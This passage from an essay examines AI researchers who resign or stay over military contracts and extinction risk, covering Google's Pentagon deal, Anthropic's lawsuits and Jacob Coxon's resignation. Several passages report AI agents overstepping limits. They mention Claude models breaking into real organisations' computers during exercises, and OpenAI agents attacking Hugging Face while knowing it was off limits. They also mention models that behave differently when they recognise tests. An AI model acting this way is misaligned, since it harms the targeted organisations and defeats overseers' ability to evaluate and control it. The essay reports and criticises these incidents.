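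| Sundar Pichai, in a letter from over 600 employees | A refusal of classified AI work | Google signed the deal |

In March *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had pulled out of Project Maven, and that the signatures of Google researchers on the legal brief added to their worry that the company might pull out again. Turner had recruited Dean and several other signers, so he may have helped delay the deal, though Google signed it the following month.

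The 25-page proposal would have created a seven-seat review body to advise on contracts. Google Cloud, which wanted the business, would have had two of the seats. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days, and Google could have overruled it but would have had to tell its AI employees in a yearly report. Experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal. The junior policy staff who read it seemed keen but told Turner to expect no answer for months. The Pentagon had set a July deadline for all its AI suppliers to accept its terms.

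Senior managers had also repeatedly assured Turner that Google would never sign such a deal. If they believed it, they had little reason to hurry. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He wanted Google to offer them and walk away if the Pentagon refused, but nobody with the power to do that had agreed to it.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat from someone so valuable would have won at least one binding limit. The strength of that inference depends on how often such threats work. Suppose there was a 30% chance that Dean had made one, and a 5% chance that Google would have secured binding limits without it. If such threats work half the time, a contract with no binding limits should lower the chance that he made one from 30% to about 18%. If they work nine times in ten, it should fall to about 4%. Turner's argument needs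 a success rate close to the higher one. But the government had just tried to cripple a company for refusing, and Pichai might have judged that losing Dean was less dangerous than risking the same treatment.

Hassabis has a different view of how to keep AI safe inside a large company. He told his biographer that he had first wanted arrangements that didn't depend on trust, but later put his energy into "creating real trust". He wanted a seat at the table so that he could help decide safety questions. Turner replies that Hassabis had a seat for every one of these decisions, and the contract still contained nothing binding. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse in private, but an employee can't check this, which is a weakness of relying on trust.

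Turner says anyone who signed the 2018 pledge should explain how staying is consistent with it, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or quit. That seems reasonable, though explaining may be easier than he thinks, because the pledge didn't define "support". A signer could say that selling a general-purpose model to an army is no more support for autonomous weapons than selling it computers. Turner answers that this army has said it wants such weapons, and that Google gave up its right to refuse. His case would be even stronger if the pledge had mentioned contracts.

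He left on 9 June without another job, having declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, so it is hard to see his resignation as a career move. The contract was one reason he left, but he also thought he might do better safety research elsewhere. He had begun to think about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, and he says he would probably have stayed a few more months if it had not. The red line seems to have determined when he left, but perhaps only partly whether he left at all.

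Turner knew of one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Dean left Google that August. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge, but Dean gave no public sign that he left because of the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic had been an enthusiastic military supplier. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

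In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance.

Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the red lines on surveillance and weapons. He argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. For example, an agency can already buy records of where people's phones have been, but it would need many analysts to work out who went to which protest, while a model could do it in an afternoon. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision. That reason could stop applying as models improve, so an employee who thinks machines should never decide to kill anyone can't count on Anthropic always agreeing with them.

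On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might invoke a Korean War-era law to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, whose author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

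Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. No American company had received the designation before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

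#### The lawsuits

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war, but by then nobody disputed that the company has no access to the models it hands over. Lin also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a Pentagon official who was still negotiating with Amodei wrote to him that they were "very close". That message casts doubt on the claim that the Pentagon feared sabotage.

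The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the other case, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's job and that he had acted within the law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The two rulings concern separate designations, so neither overrides the other. The designation Lin struck down is void unless the government wins its appeal, but the other still keeps Anthropic out of military contracts.

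On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November.

Even while the government defended the ban in court, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. But the Pentagon did move classified work elsewhere, and Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September it was close to taking all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

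### OpenAI signs, and some of its staff object

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It said it had ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also said it would run its models in the cloud under its own safety systems and involve OpenAI staff with security clearances.

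OpenAI's limits were weaker than the ones Anthropic had lost its contract over, though on paper they seemed the same. OpenAI had accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", and its contract restricted autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy and can change it. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more, while OpenAI mostly got a promise that the military would obey the rules, plus some technical means of detecting violations.

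In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone. Some of OpenAI's own employees also criticised the company, and a few days later it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

Before the deadline, hundreds of Google employees and dozens from OpenAI had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused, and warned that the Pentagon was trying to persuade each company by making it fear that another would give in. Hegseth had made a similar point at his meeting with Anthropic, saying he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all refused, he would have had far less leverage, though Elon Musk's xAI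 would probably still have supplied him.

In March a smaller group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed the legal brief that Dean signed. It took some courage to support a competitor against the government that their employers were negotiating with. But signing didn't commit anyone to leaving, and most of the signers could support Anthropic's right to refuse without deciding what they would do if their own company agreed to what Anthropic had refused.

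Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. She objected mainly to how quickly OpenAI had decided, and said she still respected her colleagues.

It is harder to tell whether the dispute drew people to Anthropic. In 2025, before the Pentagon made any threats, engineers were already far more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Someone who made the same move in April 2026 might have done so because of their conscience, their friends or the share price. Researchers would need to compare moves between the two companies before and after February, and ideally also interview people who turned Anthropic down.

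### What researchers said they would do

In 2019, a year after the Maven revolt, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Well over half strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while far fewer objected to work on military logistics. Most opponents of the weapons work said they would avoid the project or complain to a superior if their own organisation took it on, and a sizeable minority said they would resign or threaten to.

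Actual resignations have been much rarer. In 2018 about one Google employee resigned for every 300 who signed the Maven letter. In 2026 more than 600 signed the letter to Pichai, and Turner could name one person besides himself who had left over the deal. Others may have left quietly, and some who stayed may have refused particular tasks, as most of the survey's respondents said they would.

Some of the gap is the usual difference between what people say and do. But the survey's respondents were also imagining a situation that hardly anyone at these companies has faced, in which their employer had decided to work on weapons. In 2026, Google's researchers did the same work the day after the deal as the day before, improving a model that also helps people write emails. An engineer could honestly have told Zhang and Anderljung that she would never work on an autonomous weapon and still have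 stayed at Google, because nobody had asked her to work on one.

The answers also predate Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, where cheap drones became central to the defence. Many people in the field have since become more sympathetic to military work, while some have probably become less sympathetic after seeing what their own government wanted to do with AI. The 2019 figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting what staff at a frontier laboratory would do now.

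### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's argument against company red lines is better than its treatment of Anthropic. A senior official said that "legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user", according to Platformer, and Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's terms to an aircraft maker telling the air force which missions it could fly. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

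The Pentagon also had a practical worry. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, an officer facing incoming missiles might have had to call Anthropic for an exception. The idea understandably alarmed soldiers, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any say over operations beyond the limits in its terms.

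Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin underrated the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. That concession matters because Anthropic more or less did turn down the business, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In the Washington case, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government, for its part, can decline to buy a product it doesn't like, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

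A refusal to sell is a veto only when nobody else can supply the product. In February Anthropic was the only frontier company whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, so its refusal had some force. But within about seven months the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Anthropic's models, so the company didn't overrule the voters. For the same reason, its refusal probably did little to stop the uses it objected to, although it forced people to argue about them in public.

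Other critics distrust the companies without siding with the Pentagon. In *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, the technology lawyer Dobrygowski (2026) argues that technology executives now make moral claims because the public no longer believes their promises of utopia. He worries that a few executives and investors will settle moral questions before anyone else gets a say, and wants elected governments to regulate the technology instead.

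Red lines can be good for business. Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store the weekend after the ban. But Anthropic told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and Amodei couldn't have known in February how well his company would end the year. A company interested only in power would probably have taken the deal that its rivals took. Dobrygowski's worry doesn't depend on motives, though, because even a sincere executive who decides what the army may do is unelected.

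Leaving these limits to elected governments is a problem because legislators have mostly not set them. Congress has passed no statute on when autonomous weapons may kill, and the main rule on human judgement over such weapons is the Pentagon's own directive. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore leaves the decision largely to Hegseth. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted in Platformer, thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set limits. That seems the best reply to both the Pentagon and the companies. But a law permitting autonomous weapons wouldn't oblige any particular engineer to work on them, just as a law permitting abortion doesn't oblige every doctor to perform one.

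### Why use is easier to police than risk, up to a point

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published the policy that withdrew a red line on risk, its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. That same week, it accepted a presidential ban rather than give up its two red lines on how its models are used.

The difference in commercial risk explains part of this. A company that refuses to sell for surveillance loses one kind of sale, or at worst one customer, and can keep building its next model, whereas a company that stops building because its models are too dangerous may lose everything to its rivals. Refusing to sell for surveillance hurt Anthropic much more than it could reasonably have expected, but the company never had to stop training models.

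Red lines on use are also easier to put into words than red lines on a model's abilities. "We will not let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans" describes something people do on purpose. Nobody needs to estimate a probability to see that a secret police force reading everyone's messages would violate it. Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, had stopped producing clear results.

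Many cases are still unclear. Suppose a model picks 1,000 targets and a soldier approves them all in under three hours, looking at each for ten seconds. A human has authorised every strike, so the weapon isn't fully autonomous, but it is doubtful that he decided anything. Anthropic's other red line, on surveillance, protects only Americans, which would do little to reassure an engineer with family in Iran.

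Red lines on use lose much of their advantage because compliance is hard to check. Anyone who can read a contract can see whether a company has permitted a use, but hardly anyone can see whether the customer has gone ahead with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company could neither see what the military typed into Claude nor switch it off. A company's staff can at least test a dangerous model, because it sits on the company's own computers.

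Even asking how the military used its technology was risky for Anthropic. One reason the Pentagon gave for calling the company hostile was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the technology's use in a military operation. The executive had asked another supplier about it, and Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Companies need to be able to ask such questions without losing the customer if they want to know whether the customer is keeping a promise.

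Google's managers reassured staff that the military would have access to Gemini only through an interface, and would not hold the model itself. Turner suspects that the servers behind that interface will sit inside a closed military network, where nobody at Google can monitor how the model is used. If so, Google's engineers will never learn whether anyone has used their work to choose whom to kill, and those who would leave over such use won't know if their red line has been crossed.

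Owen would do better to decide that he'll leave if the company signs a contract that doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, rather than if it helps to build them. Information about that work is classified, so he could stay for years waiting for it. He could check the contract, provided that the company publishes its terms or a journalist obtains them. He would sometimes resign over a permission that the military never used, but he wouldn't have to rely on the military's word about what it had done.

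## What do people who resign over the danger of AI say, and how do those who stay answer?

Alex Turner could cite a contract when he left Google DeepMind, but most people who resign over the danger of AI have nothing so definite to cite. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it in seven posts on X. He had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, making models more powerful through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.

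### Coxon's argument

According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in public are more frightened in private. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake. He thought those at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. Coxon had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for caution, but after a few months he concluded that no company could be trusted to build AI that does most things better than people.

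The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains his complaint that safety work at both companies can't withstand competitive pressure. He didn't accuse either company of faking that work. Suppose it takes six months to test a new model properly and a rival is three months behind. Even if the safety team is honest, talented and well funded, the company will have to choose between releasing a half-tested model and losing its lead, and the rival faces the same choice.

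Coxon was kinder to Anthropic in interviews than in his posts. He had written that neither company was acting responsibly, but *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told the magazine WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and wasn't currently cutting corners. The two statements are compatible, since the more responsible of two companies may still not be acting responsibly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, came to a similar view that summer. It gave Anthropic a C+ overall, the best grade of any company it assessed, and OpenAI a C, but it gave both a D+ for how they handle the risk of extinction.

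So Coxon was mostly predicting the effects of competition. Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause and justified this partly by pointing to its rivals, which supports his prediction. Its decision in November to delay training its next model is some evidence against it, though a company in the lead can accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than one that has fallen behind.

Coxon shared David Robinson's worry that tests reveal less about models that can tell they are being tested. The day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security exercises. The company had first said the models seemed to believe those computers were part of the exercise, but it now admitted that this claim was too strong. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it also supports Coxon's point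 that the companies don't understand their models very well.

Finally, he wrote that joining the race to superintelligence is a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat program. He thought that anyone who tries to make superintelligence safe in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better way. He wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building its successors, and hoped for international agreements later. Preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

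### Which parts rest on a constraint?

Most of this argument is about expected harm. Coxon thinks that the possible loss is enormous, that competition makes it more likely, and that slowing down would make it less likely. Someone could answer all three claims with better estimates of how large and how likely the loss is.

Even if an AI company proved that it was reducing the risk of extinction, the objection to a private company deciding for everyone would remain. Suppose Anthropic could prove that its presence in the race lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 15%. That would answer the worry about competition, but nobody would have given the company permission to take the remaining 15% risk with other people's lives. If elected governments around the world had approved the same 15% risk, Coxon could no longer object that a private company was deciding for everyone, though he could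 still say the risk was too high.

This constraint is weaker than Owen's because it limits who may take the gamble, while Owen doubts that anyone may gamble with the life of a person who hasn't agreed. The demand for extraordinary confidence falls between a constraint and a calculation. It requires comparing outcomes, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, much as William Saunders does when he asks for overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

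None of this shows that every employee has to quit. Joe Carlsmith shares the objection to private companies and joined Anthropic anyway. He and Coxon may have chosen differently because their jobs differ. Carlsmith hopes that his work makes Claude safer. A pretraining researcher like Coxon removes little or no risk directly, so *s* in the replaceability formula is close to zero, and leaving lowers the risk unless a replacement would add at least as much. Coxon therefore had less to weigh up than Carlsmith, because expected harm and the constraint both favoured leaving.

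### What he gave up

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* reports. He had been there four months, and employees' first shares vest after six. If his grant was worth $8 million over four years, two more months of work would have brought him $1 million, so anyone who cared mainly about money would have waited.

This is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right, since people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

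He kept his shares in OpenAI, which may have made the sacrifice easier. The shares also gave him a reason to stay quiet, because a ban on improving models would presumably lower their value. He had criticised OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic, which counts against the suspicion that he was trying to damage Anthropic for OpenAI's benefit.

Other critics questioned his experience. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog, reports that some said he had been at Anthropic for only six weeks and that one news site said he joined in July. Coxon's own figure, four months, fits the vesting date. Either way, he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, and his account of what Anthropic's staff believe would be fairly weak evidence on its own.

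### Why this warning spread

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar complaint about OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's farewell to Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million.

The blogger paddo thinks Coxon's post spread because people who still worked at the laboratories confirmed it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks timing mattered more. Polls showed that Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March, and by September 77% were worried about higher electricity bills, so a warning about AI reached people who already disliked the industry. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one,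 so the number of views is very weak evidence of whether Coxon is right.

He also had help spreading his warning. Eighteen minutes before his first post, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him, and a few AI policy accounts shared the thread almost at once. Organising this publicity wouldn't make his warning insincere.

Politicians responded within two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the danger "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sides with the Democrats, wanted to ban AI that exceeds human abilities, but he had been working on that before Coxon resigned. But the week before, the White House had persuaded the other members of the Group of 20 to back a lighter approach to regulation, and President Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins with AI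 wins", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

The journalist Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened the public without telling people what to do. The complaint is partly fair, because Coxon offered little advice to the general public, though he did have suggestions for companies, governments and his fellow researchers. He asked the researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

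### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

When people left laboratories with similar warnings in the past, those who stayed mostly said nothing. This time several publicly agreed with the warning and kept their jobs.

In his reply, Evan Hubinger called Coxon correct and put the risk of extinction above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

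Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing what models think, wrote his own thread, speaking for himself and not the company. According to Nolan, he said that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thinks the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would otherwise win.

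Marks was explaining why companies keep building, not why he stays. Hubinger didn't explain his own choice in his reply either. The Next Web's reporter infers that Hubinger has accepted that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least about the danger, and he may well think so.

Hubinger gave part of an answer in his 2023 essay "RSPs are pauses done right", where he argued that responsible scaling policies were the most promising way to get companies to stop at dangerous levels of capability. That was a reason to support a company that had promised to pause, but it has become weaker since Anthropic dropped the promise.

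The best defence of Hubinger and Marks is probably that their work lowers the danger, a defence Carlsmith could also make. Hubinger studies how models come to deceive people, and Marks looks for ways to detect that deception. Both could be right to stay even if they accept everything Coxon wrote about the danger and agree that he was right to leave.

A weakness of this defence is that safety research might help to sell AI by making each model just reliable enough to release. When tobacco companies introduced low-tar cigarettes, many smokers switched to them instead of quitting and then inhaled more deeply, so the new brands did little or nothing for their health. A chemist who sincerely wanted to save smokers could have ended up helping to sell cigarettes. Hubinger and Marks at least warn the public that the product could kill people, which tobacco companies avoided doing for decades.

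OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that extreme caution was now needed, and two members of its safety staff said that the laboratories should slow down. Pachocki had argued a few days earlier that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. If that's true, an engineer who improves models also helps future safety researchers. But the argument works only if AI becomes good at safety research before it becomes dangerous, and Pachocki thought that racing towards self-improving AI was risky. He favoured voluntary restraint and binding rules.

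### Amodei's answer

In its official reply, Anthropic told WIRED that it had always acknowledged the dangers of AI along with the benefits, and that developers could use legally enforceable ways to coordinate. Dario Amodei went further, telling CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

The day before, Amodei (2026) had published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its next generation. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together like fanatics, also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

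His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. Each laboratory would let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

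Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't want to halt training. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows from experience what a delay can mean for a family.

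paddo sees this as a chief executive agreeing with his critic and then carrying on as before. That is a little unfair, because Coxon also favours agreements on pacing and mentions a ban only as something that may turn out to be necessary. Coxon and Amodei differ most over what a company may do in the meantime. Amodei's plan lets evaluators watch, check and report, but he doesn't propose a veto for them. Anthropic would still decide for itself how much risk to take, which is what Coxon objected to.

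Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks the same question from outside the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't trust the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei says one advantage of his plan is that companies could do the safety work without sacrificing their commercial position. That should make an agreement easier to reach, but it also means his plan would require much less of Anthropic than Coxon's ban would.

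### Lambert's case against the warning

Unlike everyone quoted so far, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks extinction is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He believes Coxon is sincere and the attacks on him are useless. He accepts that many people at the laboratories share Coxon's views, but thinks they are wrong about what comes next.

They expect self-improving AI to cause explosive progress. Lambert instead predicts what he calls "lossy self-improvement", because models are superhuman at mathematics and programming but much weaker at intuition and creativity, and people still have to make many of the decisions about how to build a model and divide up an organisation's resources.

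Such bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, research would go five times faster. Better AI couldn't speed it up further without taking over some of the remaining work. That would rule out an endless explosion, but five years of progress would still take only one. If AI took over 95% of the work, research could go twenty times faster. So Lambert could be right about the bottlenecks, and Coxon could still be right that safety researchers will run out of time.

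Lambert also thinks life inside a laboratory distorts judgement. He says that he and his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic often find the staff there out of touch, and that the staff work with "a religious energy". He grants that many of them foresaw the progress of AI better than he did, but says this doesn't make their next forecast right. That is true, but a good record is normally a reason to give someone's next forecast more weight.

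His reading of the Hugging Face attack is the least convincing part. He thinks the agents were pursuing their assigned task with skills nobody knew they had, and he sees some good news in that. A reader replied that, according to investigators, the agents knew Hugging Face was off limits and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but rarely stopped because of it. The reader added that every widely used system will eventually receive a careless or malicious instruction, so a system that pursues its instructions by any means isn't safe.

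Lambert acknowledges that he has a stake in the debate. He supports open models, which anyone can download and change, and he expects governments to restrict them severely if somebody uses one for a similar attack. He also thinks talk of extinction pushes people to extremes, so that enthusiasts dismiss every safety concern as delusion.

But he also says the laboratories don't watch their models closely enough and should face punishment for breaking the law, even by accident. An engineer could agree with him about extinction and still refuse to work at a laboratory that takes weeks to notice its models have hacked another company.

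### Earlier resignations

Others had left with warnings before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger of AI. People who resigned after him gave quite different reasons.

| Who left | Work | Main reason given | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence | Safety had lost out to products | He could no longer do the job properly |
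| Steven Adler, announced January 2025 | Safety research at OpenAI | The race between laboratories | The odds looked worse |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Pressure to set values aside | Hard to tell |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Economist at OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | The company made a decision she distrusted |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | The race, and private companies deciding for everyone | The odds looked worse |

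Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. He evidently thought a better company could do the work responsibly, an idea that Coxon tried two years later and gave up.

Adler's argument was the closest to Coxon's. He said that no laboratory had solved alignment, and that even if one wanted to develop AI responsibly, others could cut corners to catch up. He had left OpenAI quietly in November 2024 and explained why two months later, so he cannot have left because of anything the company did in the week of his announcement.

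Sharma's resignation is the hardest to interpret. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that the world was in peril from a set of connected crises, including AI, and that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. His research included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He didn't name any decision he objected to, and he planned to study poetry and, in his word, become "invisible". He may have had excellent reasons, but a colleague wondering whether to follow him couldn't have learned much from the letter.

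Hitzig resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in *The New York Times*. She wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral, but she feared that the need for revenue would gradually push OpenAI to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, whatever rules the company started with. She had also come to feel that OpenAI was no longer asking the questions she had joined to help answer, and that she was no longer useful there.

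None of the five publicly described setting a red line in advance and then seeing the company cross it. Turner came closer when he left over a contract. Adler, Coxon and Robinson were reacting to a risk that had been growing for years. When each of them left must have depended partly on temperament, savings and how tired they were. Two researchers with identical beliefs could easily resign two years apart, and a third might never resign.

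### The departures nobody hears about

We can't tell from these cases how common such reasons are. Suppose that 150 researchers leave a laboratory in a year and three of them publish warnings. The other 147 might include some who were just as frightened but kept quiet because they had signed confidentiality agreements or hoped to work in the industry again. Others will have left for more money, to start a company, or because they were tired of hearing about doom. Someone who leaves because he thinks his employer worries too much has less reason to announce it, and journalists have less reason to report it.

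The sample also leaves out everyone who worries but stays. At least 1,300 employees signed the July letter on slowing AI development, far more than have resigned in public. Hubinger and Marks spoke up only because Coxon's posts prompted them to, and many of their colleagues have presumably shared their worries only with friends.

The laboratories could learn more about why people leave by having an independent body interview everyone who does. The body could promise them anonymity and publish how many mentioned safety, money, boredom or a quarrel with their boss. It could interview them again two years later, when they would have less reason to flatter a new employer or resent the old one.

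## Does leaving achieve more than staying?

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger largely agreed about the danger of AI, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger kept his job. Both wanted the laboratories to behave differently, and it isn't obvious which choice was more likely to achieve that.

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave ("exit") or object from within ("voice"). He was particularly interested in how the two affect each other.

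A credible threat to leave makes an objection harder to ignore. Suppose 30 engineers want their company to delay a model by a month, and say they will resign if it refuses. Replacing them would cost $10 million each, or $300 million, while the delay would cost $200 million. A company that cares only about money should delay if it thinks they are more than two-thirds likely to follow through. Once they have resigned, the company has lost the $300 million whether or not it delays, so it no longer has a financial reason to delay unless it expects more people to leave.

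Actual departures can also weaken the objections of those who remain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept losing freight to lorries, even peanuts bound for the coast 800 miles away. The customers who cared most about service switched to lorries, so the railway's managers stopped hearing from the people most likely to complain. The state covered the railway's losses, so the lost revenue didn't force the managers to improve either.

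The same thing could happen to a safety team. Say that 20 of its 60 members oppose a launch, and management gives way whenever at least a third of the team objects. If eight of the 20 resign and the company replaces them with people who are happy with its plans, only 12 of 60 will object next time, and management will go ahead.

Hirschman also saw a trap in staying. Discussing American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign, he noticed that the worse an organisation's conduct becomes, the more its members may feel they must stay to prevent something worse. A worried AI researcher could use this reasoning to justify staying however great the danger. Colleagues can also deprive a dissenter of influence by treating him as the official doubter, whose objections they expect but don't act on.

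He also pointed out that people can't fully escape an organisation whose output affects everyone. A customer who changes restaurants no longer has to eat the bad food, but an engineer who leaves a laboratory is still affected by its models. If she leaves because of the danger, and not just to avoid taking part, she needs some way to influence the company from outside.

### Leaving to build a rival

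Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, announced his departure in December 2020. His sister Daniela and several colleagues left around the same time. In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which raised $124 million that May. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to take people you trust and pursue your own vision. He denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft.

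Anthropic's founders gained control of a safety programme by leaving OpenAI. Anthropic did a lot of research into what goes on inside models, and wrote its responsible scaling policy. Perhaps the founders could have persuaded OpenAI to do these things had they stayed, but Amodei evidently thought he had argued for long enough.

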